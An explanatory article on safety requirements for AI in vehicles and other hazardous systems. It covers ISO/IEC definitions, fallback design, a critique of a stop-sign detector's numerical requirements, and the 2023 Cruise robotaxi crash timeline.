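# Safety Requirements for AI Systems That Can Endanger Life, Health, Property or the Environment

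## What "safe under defined conditions" means

Safety requirements for AI systems state what a machine must not do when part of its behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers write them for automated cars, aircraft, factory robots, medical devices and process plants, and more recently for software agents built on language models. The trained part, called the *learned component*, is usually a neural network, such as one that finds pedestrians in camera images. A neural network is a program whose developers adjust many numerical weights until its outputs fit a collection of examples.

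Safety engineering developed around parts such as valves, relays and hand-written programs, whose functions engineers could specify in advance. Its vocabulary is still in use, and much of the difficulty with learned components comes from fitting them to rules that assume such a specification exists. Most of the terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often publish jointly.

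### One sentence and its history

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary TS 5723, defines safety as the "property of a system such that it does not, under defined conditions, lead to" any state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The wording goes back to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1998), the now-withdrawn standard 15026 on software integrity levels, which defined safety as "the expectation that a system does not" lead to such a state. *Trustworthiness* took its definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the standard 12207 on software life cycles, and, according to its source note, replaced "expectation" with "property". A second edition of 12207, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), replaced the 2017 edition in April 2026, and the main changes listed in its foreword do not include the definition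 of safety. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, still uses "expectation".

Someone can reasonably expect a system to be safe even if it later hurts someone, but if safety is a property of the system, a car either has it or lacks it, whatever its maker believed. The 2022 vocabulary moved expectations to its entry for trustworthiness, defined as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and a note there ties verifiability to objective evidence. This separation seems better because a system may be safe even if nobody can show it, and a maker may have respectable evidence for the safety of a system that is not safe.

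Let D be the set of defined conditions and H the set of states that endanger life, health, property or the environment. A system is safe with respect to D and H if no run of the system under any condition in D includes a state in H. No number of uneventful test drives can prove this, because a single run that includes a state in H would disprove it.

The 1998 standard softened this by attaching to each part of a system an *integrity level*, a range of values that keeps the system's risks within tolerable limits. The level concerns how reliably a part must work if it prevents danger, or how often it may fail if its failure creates danger. The safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, for industrial equipment, and its automotive counterpart (ASIL) in ISO 26262 are better-known scales that follow the same principle. Both grade how rigorously developers must build a *safety function*, a function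 meant to reach or keep a safe state when a given hazard arises. Some standards also limit how often the function may fail. The 2022 entry for safety has no such limit.

In the United States, the sentence became part of a voluntary guide, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* adds "should" before the 2022 wording. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It suggests simulation and testing in the domain of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended behaviour. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change,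 which does not affect the safety clause.

### The definition phrase by phrase

A car that drives itself through a town and approaches a pedestrian at the kerb is enough to test each phrase.

In the 1998 standard, a *system* could combine processes, hardware, software, facilities and people, so the pedestrian detector alone is neither safe nor unsafe. A mediocre detector may be part of a safe system if the car never exceeds walking pace, while a car with worn brakes may be unsafe even with an excellent detector.

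The phrase *under defined conditions* does not say who defines the conditions. A note in the 2022 vocabulary's entry for reliability gives some idea of what they look like, listing the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. The vocabulary sets no minimum, so a maker can make a safety claim easier to satisfy by narrowing the conditions. In the extreme case, the claim would be true but worthless for a car that may operate only in a locked garage.

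*Lead to* is a causal phrase that is hard to apply in traffic. If the car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a lorry hits it from behind, both the car and the lorry driver, who followed too closely, have contributed to the danger. The definition contains no rule for dividing the cause between them.

The list of *human life, health, property, or the environment* is unranked, so it doesn't settle whether a car should hit a parked van when that is the only way to avoid a cyclist. It also covers less than people usually mean by "AI safety". Privacy and security have their own entries in the same vocabulary, and a biased loan decision would hardly fit the list.

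The remaining term, *endangered*, does not specify how much danger counts. Every moving car endangers people to some extent, so on a literal reading no traffic would be safe. If the term instead means "endangered too much", somebody has to decide how much is too much.

### Risk, and how much of it is tolerable

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft standards. Its definition of safety allows for degrees, unlike the other one, and it defines those degrees using a few simpler terms.

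| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | The car and the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A broken leg |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A heavy car in motion |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The pedestrian steps into the lane ahead |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The detector misses her and the car does not brake |
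| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How often such crossings end in injury, and how bad the injuries are |

Engineers also call a hazardous situation a *hazardous state*, meaning that people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, whether or not harm follows. If the pedestrian jumps back in time, the state was still hazardous even though no harm resulted.

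A note in the guide splits the probability of harm into exposure to the hazardous situation, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose the car meets a crossing pedestrian once in 100 kilometres, its detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and in nine out of ten misses the pedestrian gets out of the way. The product, 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, is one injury in 10 million kilometres. Severity comes on top. The same rate at 20 km/h and at 60 km/h is not the same risk. (Not everyone uses the word this way: in the 2017 edition of 12207, ISO/IEC/IEEE define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes pleasant surprises.)

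Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". This sets a threshold, but the guide gives no number for it. Apart from the mention of context, the definition doesn't specify conditions, which matters when someone averages risk across them. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in sleet at dusk, and almost none otherwise, misses only one in 10,000 overall if sleet at dusk accounts for one encounter in 5,000. The car may pass on that average, even though a person who crosses in front of it in those conditions has an even chance of going undetected.

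TS 5723 has the reverse weakness. Its conditions are explicit, so the maker can leave sleet at dusk out of them and still call the car safe, even though the car drives in sleet at dusk. Within the conditions the maker does declare, the definition does not distinguish one miss in a hundred from one in a billion.

An older definition of safety includes both the acceptable risk and the conditions of use. ISO/IEC 9126-1, as reproduced in a glossary by the software vendor Squoring, defines safety as the capability of software to achieve "acceptable levels of risk of harm" and to do so "in a specified context of use". A requirement that engineers can test must specify at least these two things and the dangerous state. For the car, it might say that on streets with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow, the car must not more than once in so many million kilometres come too close to a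 pedestrian to be able to stop. Debate should then focus on which conditions and what number to set.

Guide 51 cautions against the word "safe" because the public takes it to mean protection from all hazards, when it means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". For example, it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". The word "recognized" matters here because a learned component can fail in ways its developers have never recognised.

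### Danger before the accident

*STPA Handbook*, a guide to MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, defines "hazard" differently, as a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they can be. A UBC lecture slide, *System Safety*, defines it similarly as "system conditions, together with environmental conditions, that will lead to an accident". Leveson's definition adds the worst case, which is its most important part.

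Suppose the car is driving past parked vans that hide the pavement, and someone could step into the road unseen beyond the next 15 metres. The car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect plus the braking distance, v·t + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 21 metres at 50 km/h and about 9 metres at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h the car is in a hazardous state in Leveson's sense even if the pavement is empty, because a child could be standing behind the last van. At 30 km/h it is not in a hazardous state, because it can stop within the 15 metres. Under Guide 51, there is no hazardous situation at either speed until somebody stands where the car can hit them.

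This helps in practice because designers can control the car's speed but not the child. The consultancy Acmena's *What is a hazard* illustrates this with a mopped kitchen floor. The cleaners cannot decide who walks in, but they can close off the area. The hazard for them is therefore "Wet floor open to public", and a fall is an accident that may follow. A requirement about speed near parked vans likewise covers something the designers can control. It also yields evidence sooner, because a test fleet will pass vans too fast many times before it injures anyone.

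The phrase in TS 5723 about a state that endangers people fits either sense of "hazard". Both senses remain in use, so a reader who sees a count of hazards has to check which sense applies.

### Declared conditions and three sources of danger

In automated driving, the defined conditions are called the *operational design domain* (ODD), which covers the places, speeds, weather, users and other conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. An ODD for the town car might consist of mapped streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight and no snow. Formally, an ODD is a region in a space of many variables, which makes it hard to cover every combination of conditions. Rain, low sun and a pedestrian in a dark coat may all be inside the ODD, yet the training data may contain almost no pictures of all three together. The car also has to detect when it leaves the ODD. It can use a map to check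 whether a street is included, but it has to judge whether fog is too thick with the same cameras that the fog impairs.

Danger can arise because a part breaks, for example when a camera cable comes loose or a memory chip corrupts one of the model's weights. Engineers have dealt with this kind of failure the longest, and they usually guard against it with backup parts and self-tests. ISO 26262 covers it for road vehicles.

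Dangerous behaviour can also arise when nothing has broken. The camera works and the program runs as designed, but the network still mistakes a woman in front of a glaring wet road for part of the road. This limit in what the system can do is a *functional insufficiency*, and the low sun that turned it into dangerous behaviour is a *triggering condition*. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in cars. Spare parts help little, because a second copy of the same network makes the same mistake. The 1998 standard used the term *systematic failure* for errors of this type in ordinary software. A systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause and goes away only when somebody changes the design or some other aspect of how the product is made or used. A network with fixed weights fits this description well, because it repeats its mistake when it receives the same image again.

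The owner might also use the system where its designers never meant it to work, for example by switching the town system on at motorway speed. Under TS 5723, the claim of safety doesn't cover this use. Under Guide 51 it may, because the guide includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and it is easy to predict that a tired driver will want help on the motorway.

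Leveson (2004) saw a similar division in the models behind accident investigation. Most describe a chain of events, and she argued that such models work well for losses caused by the failure of physical components. Her own method also covers accidents in which no component fails.

A maker can move a danger from one group to another by changing the declared conditions. If a car's detector performs badly in low sun, the maker can improve the detector or declare low sun outside the ODD. The second option reclassifies the functional insufficiency as use outside the declared conditions. This can be an honest solution if the car detects low sun and responds safely, but otherwise it changes only the document and the danger remains.

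### Ways to fail safely

A system's *fallback* is what it does to reach a safe state when it fails or leaves its ODD. A *safe state* is one in which the risk is tolerable. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, has a stricter test in its *safety* entry for electrical energy storage (2023), which counts a system as being in a safe state only if no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk.

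The software quality model ISO/IEC 25010 divides this capacity into five sub-characteristics, which the ISO 25000 website lists under *Safety*: *operational constraint*, keeping operation within safe parameters when a hazard appears; *risk identification*, recognising a course of events that exposes life, property or the environment to unacceptable risk; *fail safe*, automatically entering a safe mode after a failure; *hazard warning*, alerting people or internal controls early enough for them to react; and *safe integration*, staying safe when engineers join the product to other components. Four of these depend on the system detecting that something is wrong, which is where learned components cause the most trouble.

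A hand-written program that reads a pressure gauge can contain a line that rejects any value the gauge could not produce, but a neural network turns every image of the right size into an output, and has no such safeguard unless somebody builds a check around it. Many classifiers end in a function called softmax, which converts the raw scores z₁ to zₙ for n classes into numbers pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)). These add up to one for any input, so a picture of something that belongs to none of the classes still yields a full set of apparent probabilities, and the largest can be close to one. An inspector also can't check the weights against a specification of "pedestrian", because there is none, only the training images and a score on some test images. Developers can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate system that checks during operation whether the network's inputs or outputs can be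 relied on, but many monitors are statistical too and let some unfamiliar inputs through.

The simplest fallback is to stop. In rules for automated vehicles, the resulting stable stopped state is called a minimal or mitigated risk condition, depending on the rule. Stopping works better for a robot arm than for a car in a tunnel, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Someone has to specify when and where to stop, and a car may have to choose the place using the same perception that has just become doubtful. If it has not detected a person beside it, it cannot reliably choose a spot clear of people.

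Continuing with reduced function avoids some of that. A car might slow to 20 km/h or stop changing lanes. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary treats this as part of resilience, which includes the capability "to degrade gracefully when this is necessary". To specify the reduced mode, engineers need to know which functions they can still trust. In a conventional program, they can often trace which modules share a fault. But a single neural network may use most of the same weights to detect cars and people, and a fault in detecting one is weak evidence about whether it can still detect the other.

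Whether handing over to a person is safe depends heavily on time. The person needs seconds, possibly many, to look up and understand the scene, so the warning has to precede the danger. A failing pump may vibrate for days before it seizes, but a missed pedestrian gives no warning, because the later stages of the program cannot distinguish a street where the network has overlooked someone from an empty one. NIST reasonably says that risk management may need human intervention where an AI system cannot detect or correct its errors, but a person who relies on the system for the alarm cannot help when the system fails to detect the error.

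Some systems can decline to answer. For example, a program that reads medical images may return "no result" and send the patient to a doctor. The designers have to set a threshold for declining. A program that declines more images makes fewer errors but is less useful. If the threshold applies to the network's own confidence, the softmax problem applies again, since an unfamiliar image can score high. Declining is safe only if someone else can answer in time.

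The remaining option is a switch to a simpler controller, a conventional program whose behaviour engineers can analyse in full. The learned controller runs until a monitor detects a problem and hands control to the simple one. The condition for switching is exact in principle. The switch must happen before the system leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring it to safety. To place the boundary, engineers must bound how far the learned controller could push the system between two checks of the monitor. Without a specification, they usually have to assume the worst output it could physically command. They must then accept either a wide margin with frequent switching or a narrower margin that relies on tests. The monitor also needs accurate information about the system's true state. If it gets a pedestrian's position from the same network the learned controller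 uses, it will miss that network's errors.

Tests can narrow these gaps but not close them. NIST points out that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that opaque systems make risks harder to measure. NIST adds that the data a system depends on can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, so even a good test result can become outdated. Developers can offer a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the town car, the safety case would have to show how the miss rate on test images relates to the streets and weather in the ODD, and that the car can still reach a safe state after the misses that remain.

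## A stop-sign detector: from a hazard to a numerical requirement

A self-driving car also has to notice stop signs, because missing one can put it in front of crossing traffic. Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, worked through this problem for BSI, Britain's national standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from the number of signs a vehicle may miss and derives the score a neural network must reach in tests. The example illustrates a recent specification for AI in road vehicles and does not document the approval of a real car. Hawkins writes as an insider, since he sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee behind the specification.

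### What the three documents ask for

ISO 26262-3, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, but not how well the system performs when it works as designed. Engineers list possible hazards and combine each with a driving situation to get a *hazardous event*. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. The engineers rate each event for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether somebody can still avert the injury).

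These ratings determine the ASIL. The top class in all three gives ASIL D, the strictest grade. Each drop of one class in any rating lowers the grade by one, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings leave room for judgment. Controllability, for instance, depends on what average drivers can do, and as Kugler Maag points out, somebody has to define an average driver. If nobody in the car is watching the road, only other road users can react, so controllability will tend to be rated poorly.

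ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. It calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, whether in the specification or in a component's performance. Developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, look for triggering conditions, and evaluate both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. If the risk is too high, they can change the system, restrict its function or have it hand control to a person.

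ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, it cannot give detailed requirements because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project has to write its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the other two standards. A manufacturer therefore can't look up how many stop signs a car may miss.

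That is unlikely to change soon. ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision in February 2026. On 16 March 2026 it abandoned a proposed second part with general requirements. On 7 October 2026 it registered a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, this time as a full International Standard, along with a first part on definitions and concepts. The new Part 2 is meant to contain requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are meant to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early step, and the 2024 specification stays in use until a new text appears.

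### From missed signs to camera frames

In Hawkins's vehicle, a camera sends a series of images, or frames, to a neural network that draws a box around each object and labels it. A database collects these detections over time and combines them with information from other channels. A decision component uses the database to control the car. Hawkins assumes that other engineers handle broken hardware, so he deals only with functional insufficiencies.

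His chain begins with an analysis of how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. He assigns this analysis to ISO 26262, which is odd because a network that misses a sign in glare has no fault. The acceptance criteria in ISO 21448 seem a better place for it. He does not specify the permitted number. The engineers divide it by the number of stop signs the vehicle will probably encounter in 1,000 miles to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign.

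The calculations in the rest of this section are not Hawkins's; they use assumed figures to test his wording. If the car meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one of them, the allowed probability of missing a given sign is 1/500, or 0.2%.

Each sign appears in many frames, so the decision component can wait for several detections before it acts. The system architect decides how many it needs, and the car's speed and brakes determine how early it needs them. Hawkins derives Safety Requirement 1 (SR1) from these considerations. SR1 requires the network to correctly detect and locate stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

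The 80-metre distance is plausible for a town. With a half-second delay and a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop. That leaves 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to recognise the sign. Above roughly 60 km/h, the car could not stop this gently within 80 metres even if it recognised the sign at once.

### One sign in twenty

The 95% figure is harder to defend. At 50 km/h the car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, which gives about 57 frames at an assumed 10 frames a second. If the network has a 5% probability of missing the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the probability that it misses the sign in all 57 is 0.05⁵⁷, or less than 10⁻⁷⁴, so practically no car would pass a sign without detecting it.

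But the errors are not independent, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same sign with the same ivy on it and low sun behind it. In the extreme case, out of every twenty signs, a detector finds nineteen in every frame and the twentieth in none. It misses 5% of the frames, so it meets SR1. But it also misses 25 of the 500 signs per 1,000 miles, when the car is allowed to miss only one.

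SR1 also gives a frame at 78 metres the same weight as a frame at 8 metres. Only about the first 18 of the 57 frames come early enough for a gentle stop. If a detector misses all 18 of those frames for one sign in seven, and misses no others, it misses about 4.5% of all frames and still meets SR1. It eventually detects every sign, but for one in seven the car has to brake harder than its designers intended.

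Real detectors lie somewhere between the extremes, and a percentage of frames is not enough to determine where. Hawkins knows that the car makes one decision per sign, and he describes how the decision component gathers evidence over several frames. But he makes no assumption about how misses cluster, which is needed to convert a probability per sign into a percentage of frames.

Setting the requirement for each stop sign would avoid the gap. For example, the network might be required to deliver three correct detections before the car comes within 55 metres, for at least 499 of every 500 stop signs. This uses the same unit as the tolerable miss rate and makes it easier to judge whether a test is large enough. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one sign in 500, a test fleet would have to pass about 1,500 different signs without a miss. A set of 1,500 frames could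 come from only 27 signs.

### Phantom signs and misplaced signs

SR2 concerns false detections. A car that brakes for an advertising board risks a rear-end collision, and its unpredictable behaviour may lead another driver to overtake suddenly. Hawkins writes that where no stop sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He probably means that more than 99% of such frames must produce no detection. But the sentence can also mean that the network must not report a sign to which it assigns a probability above 99%. A detector that reported every tree as a stop sign with 98% confidence would comply with that second reading. A tester would have to count frames under the first reading and check the network's confidence values under the second.

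Even the stricter reading allows a lot of errors. At 10 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% per frame means six false detections a minute, or one every 140 metres at 50 km/h. If these were independent and the car braked only after three detections in a row, it would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours. However, an advertising board that resembles a stop sign does so in many consecutive frames. If the false detections come in runs of 30, the same 1% rate produces one run every five minutes, and the car would brake for each of them even with the three-detection rule.

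As a possible remedy, Hawkins mentions combining the camera with the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is at that place. This suits fixed signs, but not the ones that fold out from American school buses.

SR3 requires the system to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If the system assigns a motorway exit's stop sign to the car's own lane, the car may brake abruptly. Unlike SR1, SR3 has no percentage, so under a literal reading a single sign placed 1.3 metres off would breach it.

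### One score for three requirements

Developers can't train a network directly on safety requirements stated in metres and missed signs, so Hawkins translates them into machine-learning requirements. The first, MLR1, is a *mean average precision* (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs.

The calculation starts with *intersection over union* (IoU), which measures the overlap between the network's box and the box a person drew around the sign. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU exceeds a set threshold, often 0.5. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that the network finds.

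Precision and recall both depend on how confident the network must be before its detections count. To avoid choosing a confidence threshold, the tester ranks all detections from most to least confident and calculates precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the sum of Pₖ(Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁), where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall after the k-th detection. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the network makes five detections, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each correct detection raises recall by a quarter. Precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the sign the network missed contributes zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69.

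The "mean" is usually an average over all classes of object. Hawkins's images contain 43 classes of sign, so a network that never found a stop sign could still average 0.90 if it scored 0.92 on the other 42. His wording excludes such a network as long as testers calculate the score for stop signs alone.

Hawkins chose mAP because it combines recall (SR1), precision (SR2) and location (SR3) in one number. He warns that developers need to understand how the three combine and have to justify the limit of 0.90. That would be hard, because a detector can pass MLR1 without meeting SR1. A detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test images without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes MLR1 but can't reach the 95% recall in SR1 at any confidence level. A limit of 0.95 would at least rule out this case, since average precision can't exceed the detector's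 highest recall.

The test result for false detections depends on the choice of images. With 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the car is within 80 metres of one for only 2.5% of its journey. A detector that just meets SR1 and the stricter reading of SR2 would raise a false alarm in almost 1% of all frames and correctly detect a sign in about 2.4%, so 29% of its detections would be false. If every test image contained a stop sign, the test would not include the false alarms on stretches of road without one, and the same detector would look nearly flawless.

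The problem is worst for location. Suppose the car uses a single camera and estimates the distance to a sign of known size from the size of its box. If the network draws a box inside the true one with half its area, the IoU is 0.5 and the estimated distance is √2 times the true distance. A sign 80 metres away then appears to be 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres, while SR3 allows 1.2 metres. For sideways position, an IoU of 0.5 is stricter than SR3, because the box around a sign 75 centimetres wide can shift by only 25 centimetres.

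To rely on the mAP score, developers need to know that every detection that violates the distance in SR3 also fails the IoU test. Hawkins wants them to show the converse, that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance in SR3, which does not establish this. The 33-metre error shows that a detection may violate SR3 and still pass the IoU test.

A composite score is still useful for comparing candidate networks during development. When Hawkins chooses among them, he weighs false positives against false negatives and considers what each would do to the vehicle, so he separates two kinds of error that mAP had combined. It would be safer to test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately as well.

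### Weather in words and in numbers

MLR2 extends the 0.90 requirement to a list of conditions. Rain and fog can each be none, low, medium or high. Glare is either absent or comes from an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees, and ambient light is normal, bright or dark. Up to half of the sign may be hidden, and damage to it may be minor or severe. The network must reach its score "over" these ranges, which could mean on average or in every condition. If it means on average, a network could fail in dark, foggy conditions and still meet the requirement by scoring well in sunshine.

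Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* describes a stricter idea of robustness, in which a network that recognises 90% of cars might have to keep that same rate at any time of day. Hawkins sets only a minimum, which seems enough for safety if it applies to each condition separately.

Hawkins follows ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), for the operating conditions as a whole. The standard provides a hierarchy of terms for describing an ODD, from fixed features such as road geometry and signs to changing ones such as weather, light and traffic. The hierarchy helps developers avoid missing a category, but they still have to set the limits themselves, and a test engineer can't check a limit such as "high fog".

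*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), a paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, defines such conditions numerically for a self-parking car. It grades fog by visibility in metres, rain by centimetres per hour and light in lux. Its densest class of fog has visibility below 60 metres.

Hawkins's requirements conflict when fog limits visibility to 60 metres. No camera can then see the sign from the farthest 20 of the 80 metres in SR1, so even a perfect network would find it in only about 75% of the frames. Either the ODD has to exclude such fog, or the car has to slow down so that a shorter distance is enough, in which case the distance in SR1 would have to vary with visibility and speed.

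### German images for British roads

Hawkins turns the machine-learning requirements into five requirements for the data. His vehicle is meant for British roads, but he uses about 52,000 images from German roads.

| Requirement | What Hawkins does about it |
|---|---|
| DR1: images represent what the vehicle's own camera will see | Uses images from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
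| DR2: images show only signs found on UK roads | Removes images of German signs that do not apply there |
| DR3: each box contains the entire sign, including hidden parts | Trains the people who draw the boxes and checks random samples |
| DR4: every sign in the British regulations has the same number of samples | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and leaves out surplus speed-limit signs |
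| DR5: samples cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Adds artificial fog, glare and rain |

Some of these measures do more to change the requirement than to meet it. The merger may make the classes equal in size, but the individual wildlife signs will still have unequal numbers of examples. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks.

DR5 is hard to meet without artificial images. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some are not viable, but if all were, 52,000 images would provide about 30 per combination, or fewer than one for each of the 43 classes. Hawkins uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks random samples of the AI's output. A person can judge whether a generated raindrop looks right, but it's harder to tell whether it affects the network as a real one would.

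Stop signs are a favourable case for borrowed images, because Germany and Britain both use a red octagon with the word STOP. But Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so the signs tend to stand on opposite sides of the picture. Developers can't simply mirror the images, because that would also reverse the lettering. The hedges, buildings and objects a network might mistake for a sign also differ between the two countries.

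German images can therefore support the claim that the network has learned what a stop sign looks like, but they can't show how often it will miss one in Britain, which is the rate the chain of requirements started from. Hawkins insists that people who had no part in development assemble the final test images, and he adds difficult combinations such as fog with a half-hidden sign in poor light. This independence is valuable, but it doesn't make German images representative of British roads. Measuring the British miss rate would require photographs of many different stop signs on British roads, taken with the vehicle's own camera.

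### The result in artificial haze

Hawkins expects fog to be particularly hard for the camera on his vehicle. He adds artificial haze to the test images and increases it until the network falls below its requirement. The selected network keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

To use this result, a manufacturer has to work out what density of real fog 0.5 corresponds to. Suppose 0.5 means that half the contrast is lost. In fog, the share of contrast that remains over a distance d is e^(−βd), where β measures the density of the fog, and visibility is about 3/β by the usual convention. If the sign is 80 metres away, losing half the contrast corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If it is 20 metres away, the visibility is only about 85 metres. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance would put these two visibilities in different classes of fog. Uniform haze over a picture has no single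 equivalent on the road, because real fog hides distant things more than near ones.

MLR2 also includes high fog. If high fog lies above 0.5, the network has failed. Hawkins suggests that the developers can then agree with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle that the car should operate only up to a certain level of fog, which it must be able to recognise.

Hawkins also wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test doesn't show whether it does, because the test includes no human drivers. People may well struggle to spot a sign in the same images, but somebody would have to measure that.

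### Rejected images and the safe state

A preprocessing step can reject an image before it reaches the network if, for example, the image is too dark or noisy or the camera has dead pixels. Hawkins notes that a rejection could trigger a mechanism elsewhere in the vehicle that brings the vehicle to a safe state. The preprocessing step would then act as a simple runtime monitor. It can detect a dirty lens, but not that the network has missed a sign in a sharp, well-lit image.

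Rejection also affects SR1. If rejected frames don't count, developers can raise the detection rate by rejecting more of the difficult ones. If they do count, a cautious filter lowers the measured detection rate, although it may make the car safer. SR1 would have to specify how to treat rejected frames, preferably by counting every sign the car passes, even if its frames were rejected.

The fallback has no numbered requirement. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during one rejected frame, which hardly matters, but it travels 14 metres during ten in a row. Somebody has to decide how many consecutive rejected frames are too many and whether the car should then slow down, hand over to a person or stop.

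## Robotaxi incidents in which the fallback failed

Operators of robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a driver, must decide in advance when a car in difficulty should slow down, call a person or stop. In two incidents, the car stopped but the fallback failed when it started moving again. In San Francisco in 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman and stopped, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. In Austin in 2026, a car operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

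### Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the accident. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission as an appendix to a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators, after redacting many passages. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the details scattered across the two documents into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light.

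At about 9.29 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

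| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi first detects the woman | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
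| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off again | Up to 12 km/h |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 |

The robotaxi's perception worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. The software classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her without a break for about 36 of the 38 seconds, but recognised her only intermittently in the last two. The unbroken tracking covered roughly 95% of the time, the same share of frames in which Hawkins's network has to find a stop sign. The robotaxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

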